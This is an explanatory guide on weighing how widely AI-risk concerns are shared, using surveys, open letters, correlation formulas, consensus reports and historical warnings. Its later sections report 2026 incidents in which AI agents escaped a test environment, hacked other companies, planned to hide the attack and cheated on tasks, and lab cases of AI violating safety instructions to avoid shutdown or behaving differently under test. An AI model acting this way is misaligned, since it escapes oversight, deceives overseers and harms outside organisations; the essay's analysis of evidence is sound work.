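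A signature on an open letter is evidence of support only for what the letter says, and some people sign without agreeing with all of it. *Why They're Worried* (2023) surveyed early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause and concluded that even the first few hundred didn't all agree with every line or feel certain that AI poses an existential risk.

### Step 2: Find comparable survey figures

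Next, a reader can check how many experts, and how many members of the public, agree with the concern when asked about it, raise it unprompted, and consider it a priority. A headline usually gives only one of these six figures.

Figures for different concerns are comparable only if they count the same kind of answer. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 66% of American adults were "extremely" or "very" concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. The fairer comparison is with the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival, not with the headline figure of 73%, which includes people who were less concerned.

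Response rates also depend on how they are calculated. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its survey of researchers by comparing its response rate of 15% with 4% for the UCL survey. That 4% matches the share of invited researchers whose answers the UCL team analysed, whereas the published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' rate is higher than either figure, but a reader needs to calculate both surveys' rates in the same way to know the size of the gap.

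### Step 3: Check whether support crosses communities, countries and interests

Agreement means more when it comes from people who usually disagree. To judge a community's concern, a reader can look for supporters who built their careers outside it and for well-informed people who reject the claim. The fear that AI could cause human extinction has both supporters like Geoffrey Hinton, who built his career outside the AI safety community, and well-informed critics like Yann LeCun.

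The evidence about experts covers more countries than the evidence about the public. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what researchers from more than 90 countries told UCL worried them most. Most recent public polling about AI and human survival comes from the United States.

Interests are harder to judge. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all supported slowing AI development. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and that AI stocks fell that week. People who say something that could cost them money are more likely to mean it. But Martin also compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company is willing to slow down only if the others do. A joint slowdown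 would cost each company less than slowing down alone, so supporting one is a smaller sacrifice than it looks.

All of the signatories of the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* worked at companies building advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They work for competing companies, but they share a profession, read the same research, move between the same employers and hear the same rumours.

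### Step 4: Count independent sources

The letter eventually had 1,386 signatures. If the signatories had all studied the danger separately, their agreement would be strong evidence. But many probably learned about it from the same people, and some may have signed because a colleague did.

The formula used earlier for forecasts gives an idea of how much this matters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

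Here *n* is the number of people and *r* is the average correlation between their opinions. If *n* independent people make estimates with the same variance σ² (a measure of how far their errors spread), the average of their estimates has a variance of σ²/*n*. Correlated errors multiply this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The formula divides *n* by that factor to give the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate.

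For the letter, suppose that *r* is 0.1. The effective number is then 1,386 / (1 + 1,385 × 0.1), or about 10. The result depends heavily on *r*:

| Correlation (*r*) | Effective number for 1,386 people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,386 |
| 0.001 | 581 |
| 0.01 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

More signatures from the same kind of people add little evidence. With ten times as many signatories and the same correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent opinions would still be about 10, because it can never exceed 1/*r*. One careful outsider who independently reached the same conclusion would add more than thousands of additional insiders.

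Reposts are even less independent. Jacob Coxon's post had 164,000 reposts within five days, but they all passed on the same warning, and people can repost a warning without checking it. If *r* were 0.9, those reposts would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent opinions.

Each signatory still counts in full toward the number of people who share a concern. The effective number matters when somebody uses their agreement as evidence that the concern is correct.

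### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every person as equally accurate and every pair as equally correlated. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) covers the same idealised case. The evidence from *N* experts is *N* times as strong as the evidence from one if their judgments are uncorrelated, but no stronger if they are perfectly correlated. But real signatories form clusters, such as research teams whose members discuss AI every day, with weaker links between clusters.

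The formula also assumes a simple average, but other ways of combining opinions can do better. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) shows that, in special cases, giving each opinion the right weight can cancel correlated errors completely. For example, if Bea always overshoots by exactly twice as much as Ann, then doubling Ann's estimate and subtracting Bea's gives the correct answer. Nobody knows of any such pattern in people's estimates of AI risk.

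Bias is a bigger problem. The average squared error of a group's average estimate is *b*² + σ²/*m*, where *b* is the bias everyone shares and *m* is the effective number. Adding people can shrink only the second term. If everybody in a field overestimates a risk by 10 percentage points, the average of a million of their estimates will still be 10 points too high. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) examines how bias and lack of independence affect whether a group's combined judgment beats that of a randomly chosen member.

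A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thought disaster was, since someone who saw a 2% chance and someone who saw a 60% chance could both have signed.

The correlation between people's errors is hard to measure, so an *r* of 0.1 is only an illustration. People can agree because they are right, as two astronomers may when they predict the same eclipse without copying each other. To separate shared errors from shared knowledge, researchers need many questions with known answers. They could use past forecasts about AI's abilities, but people who make independent errors about test scores might still share the same mistake about extinction. Signatures on a letter can't help, because everyone who signed it agrees with it, whatever the correlation in the field as a whole. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that independence often fails in practice and that social influence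 can make correlated errors worse.

### Step 5: Look for acceptance by bodies that must satisfy many parties

A report by a committee with members from rival countries and schools of thought is usually a better guide to shared opinion than a statement by an activist group, which can publish whatever its members believe. The committee usually has to drop or qualify claims that some of its members reject.

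The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to this ideal. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The published list includes China, India and Britain but not the United States, although many Americans helped write the report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reviewed drafts, as did civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. The senior advisers included Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear an AI catastrophe. They also included Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

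Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about loss of control. Some find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. This shows that loss of control has become a respectable topic, but not that experts generally expect it to happen. They are more definite about cyberattacks, because criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in their operations.

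The nominated experts gave technical feedback, but the writing team had full discretion over the content, and governments didn't endorse the text. The text is therefore stronger evidence that a concern is widely shared than a letter from like-minded people, but weaker evidence than a treaty.

A second body, a scientific panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, reported in July 2026. Its members came from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse every point.

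The panel's agreed text is a better guide to its members' shared concerns than what its leaders said at the launch. In the executive summary, the members warn of "catastrophic outcomes" but don't mention extinction. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), co-chair Maria Ressa went further, saying that the risks to "our species" were too high.

These four sources also share contributors, so they don't count as four separate confirmations. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the report. At least six of the Delphi study's co-authors helped write the report, and another, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, led the survey of national security practitioners.

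*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also has a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. This shows only that the contributors thought the question worth studying, and someone sceptical of the risk could agree.

Laws are another test, because a bill needs votes from legislators with different priorities. New York, Illinois and California have enacted laws on the safety of the most advanced AI. In September 2026, the laws' main sponsors called the summer's AI incidents a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their statement describes a danger to digital infrastructure and essential services, and doesn't mention extinction. All five sponsors are Democrats, so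 a reader would need to check how Republicans voted on each bill to see whether support crosses party lines.

Politicians may also endorse a warning for narrower reasons than the people who wrote it. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) backed the employees' letter but called for rules mainly on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity.

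### Four concerns compared

The table applies the procedure to four concerns. The expert and public responses in each row come from different surveys, so small differences between them mean little.

| Test | Extinction through loss of control | AI-enabled cyberattack | Job loss | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agreement, experts | At least half gave it a 10% chance or more (AI Impacts, 2023) | Cybercrime among the top three harms on a list; share unknown (UCL, 2024) | 25% highly concerned (Pew Research Center, 2024 data) | 70% highly concerned (Pew Research Center, 2024 data) |
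| Prompted agreement, public | 38% very concerned about human survival, from any cause (Quinnipiac, 2026) | Cybercrime among the top three harms on a similar list in Britain; share unknown | 56% highly concerned (Pew Research Center, 2024 data) | 66% highly concerned (Pew Research Center, 2024 data) |
| Unprompted mention, experts (UCL, 2024) | Up to 8.4% | Unknown; part of the 10.6% who named malicious use | 7.1% | 8.8% |
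| Unprompted mention, public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Priority, experts: in top three of 24 risks (Saeri and colleagues) | Unknown for extinction; at most 21.6% for misaligned AI | 26.8%, including weapons | At most 21.6%, including inequality | 22.1% for disinformation and influence |
| Priority, public | About 2% expect extinction and put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
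| Support across communities, countries and interests | Partial; well-informed experts reject it | Broad among experts and officials | Broad among the public; economists disagree about the scale | Broad among experts and the public |
| Evidence besides opinion | Laboratory tests and smaller incidents | Real attacks and newly found software flaws | Employment studies | Documented cases and persuasion experiments |
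| Effective number of independent opinions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Acceptance by broad bodies | Yes, as a disputed possibility | Yes, as a present danger | Yes, but with its size in dispute | Yes, as a present harm |

The AI Impacts figure in the table is based on researchers' median answer of 10% when asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by losing control, which means at least half of them answered 10% or higher. The UCL figures reflect how respondents prioritized concerns as well as which ones they mentioned unprompted. In the Delphi study, the fifth most common choice had 21.6%, and neither misaligned AI nor job loss was in the top five, so 21.6% is the upper limit for each.

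Concern about false information is the most evenly shared, with experts and the public almost equally concerned. The share of the public worried about job loss is more than twice the share of experts. Both findings come from 2024 Pew Research Center data, and concern about jobs has grown since.

No single test is enough to show how widely a concern is shared. Experts chose cyberattacks, together with weapons, more often than any other risk, and international bodies treat cyberattacks as a present danger, but there is hardly any comparable evidence on how much the public worries about them. Extinction, by contrast, has been polled often, and many people agree with the concern when asked, but few experts mention it first and hardly any voters give it priority.

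The empty row for the public's unprompted worries is the easiest to fill. Pollsters have asked open questions about extinction rather than about AI. *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) surveyed 1,452 adults in Britain, and roughly 9% named AI. In an earlier survey that Rethink Priorities cites, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people included AI in their answers to an open question. Both surveys mentioned extinction to respondents, so the figures don't measure how many people would bring up extinction if asked what worried them about AI.

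### Does wide agreement make a claim more likely to be true?

Agreement can be evidence, but only under certain conditions. According to a result usually credited to the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet, if people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

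Many voters know something about AI and job loss because they can see what AI does at their own workplace. Nobody has comparable experience of human extinction, and there is little reason to think an ordinary person's guess about it is better than chance. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll matters a great deal to a politician deciding what voters will accept, but it is very weak evidence about what AI will do. The fact that many people never think about extinction is also very weak evidence.

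### Does a niche origin count against a claim?

Rejecting a concern only because it has few supporters outside the small community that promoted it would commit the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though dreams are an unreliable way to do chemistry.

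Concern about AI also has a broader origin than critics suggest. Bengio and colleagues trace the fear of losing control to several founders of computing, including Norbert Wiener, Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

Considering a source's bias need not be a fallacy. Most people can't check the arguments about superintelligence themselves, so they have to rely on testimony, and a biased source gives weaker testimony. The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely the source would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not.

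Suppose someone thinks a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, which is odds of 1 to 19. A careful group would issue a warning 90% of the time if the disaster were coming and 30% of the time if it weren't. Its warning is three times as likely if the disaster is coming, so it raises the odds to 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. If the group were so committed to its view that these rates were 90% and 85%, the same warning would raise the probability only to about 5.3%.

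The biased warning barely changes the listener's estimate, and it doesn't push the probability below 5%. Discovering that a community is insular is therefore a reason to ignore its confidence, but not to believe the opposite. The same calculation applies to dismissals, so an investor who would call AI safe whatever the evidence gives listeners little reason to feel reassured.

People can examine an argument, unlike testimony, without trusting the person who made it. If a critic checks each premise of an argument that AI could cause extinction and finds it sound, the author's friends and funders no longer matter. But bias can still affect which arguments the critic hears. A community that has spent 20 years looking for ways AI could go wrong will have found more of them than ways it could go right, so even someone who judges each argument fairly may get a lopsided picture. This is a practical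 problem because AI safety researchers are insular and their critics have similar habits.

Evidence from outside the community is therefore the most valuable kind. It doesn't depend on the community's judgment, and it can surprise either side.

### What the incidents of 2026 show about extinction

The AI incidents of summer 2026 provided some outside evidence. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated the attack and planned how to hide it. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

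METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, belong to the AI safety community. But they relied on tens of thousands of messages the agents left behind, which are firmer evidence than anyone's opinion about superintelligence. Reuters and independent security researchers uncovered other attacks, some of which OpenAI later confirmed. OpenAI described the agents' actions in one of these attacks as benign.

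People can more easily dispute what the incidents mean than what happened. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her forecasts were also among those that others in the community relied on most. If many of these people now repeat her judgment, they will add little evidence for it.

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a severe loss of control. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. The incidents are evidence of all three on a small scale. The agents could escape and conceal what they were doing, did so without anyone asking them to, and could reach other companies' computers.

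The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. According to Martin, the agents escaped to cheat on their assigned tasks, which doesn't require wanting power over people. Investigators reconstructed what had happened. The incidents don't show that AI systems could stop people from ever regaining control, or that they could kill everyone if they did. A sceptic could reasonably expect many break-ins like these and still expect companies to contain each one.

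By the earlier calculation, incidents like these would raise a 5% estimate of an AI catastrophe to about 9.5% if they were certain in a world heading for one and had a 50% chance of happening in a world that wasn't. Someone who thought them almost certain in the safer world too would hardly change their estimate. Much of the disagreement after the summer is about how likely such incidents would be in the safer world, which nobody has measured.

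Government-backed assessments add evidence from people who don't sell AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control, and that agents couldn't yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause one. Their evidence ended in December 2025, before the summer's incidents, so some of these conclusions may be out of date. In July, the United Nations panel reported laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

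Good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards, because models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. Researchers also sometimes create artificial situations to provoke bad behaviour that may be rare in ordinary use. The United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, which justifies caution but doesn't mean the agents will cause a catastrophe.

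The evidence about AI-enabled cyberattacks is much more direct. Within weeks of testing, a new model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed 20–30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, when they used advanced AI to look for them. Defenders found and repaired these flaws, but attackers could use the same ability. A reader can see that the danger is real without trusting anyone's forecast, although it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

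### Two earlier warnings from small groups

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The gases seemed harmless, and companies that made them disputed the theory. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Later measurements linked the loss to chlorine from CFCs, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFC production. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger, although they had expected a gradual thinning rather than a hole over Antarctica.

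In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He drew on *Famine 1975!*, in which the brothers William and Paul Paddock had made a similar forecast a year earlier, so the two books weren't independent warnings. Famines did kill many people that decade, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but far fewer than Ehrlich predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice helped farmers grow much more food than he had expected.

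Evidence that didn't depend on the people who gave the warnings settled both questions. Ozone measurements supported Molina and Rowland's warning, and harvests and death rates contradicted Ehrlich's. Neither the number of people who gave each warning nor its popularity showed whether it was right. Ehrlich's book was a bestseller, while Molina and Rowland began with a scientific paper that few members of the public read. These two hand-picked examples show that a small group can be right or wrong, but not how often small groups are right.

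Forecasts of extinction are harder to check because nobody would be left to confirm them. A warning can also lead people to prevent the disaster it describes, as warnings about CFCs did, and then look exaggerated afterwards. Readers therefore have to test the smaller claims along the way, such as whether more capable AI systems evade monitoring more often, and whether people keep regaining control when they do. People who expect a catastrophe and people who don't could both write down what they expect to see over the next two years. A group that does this, and changes its estimates when it is wrong, deserves more trust than its size or origin would suggest.
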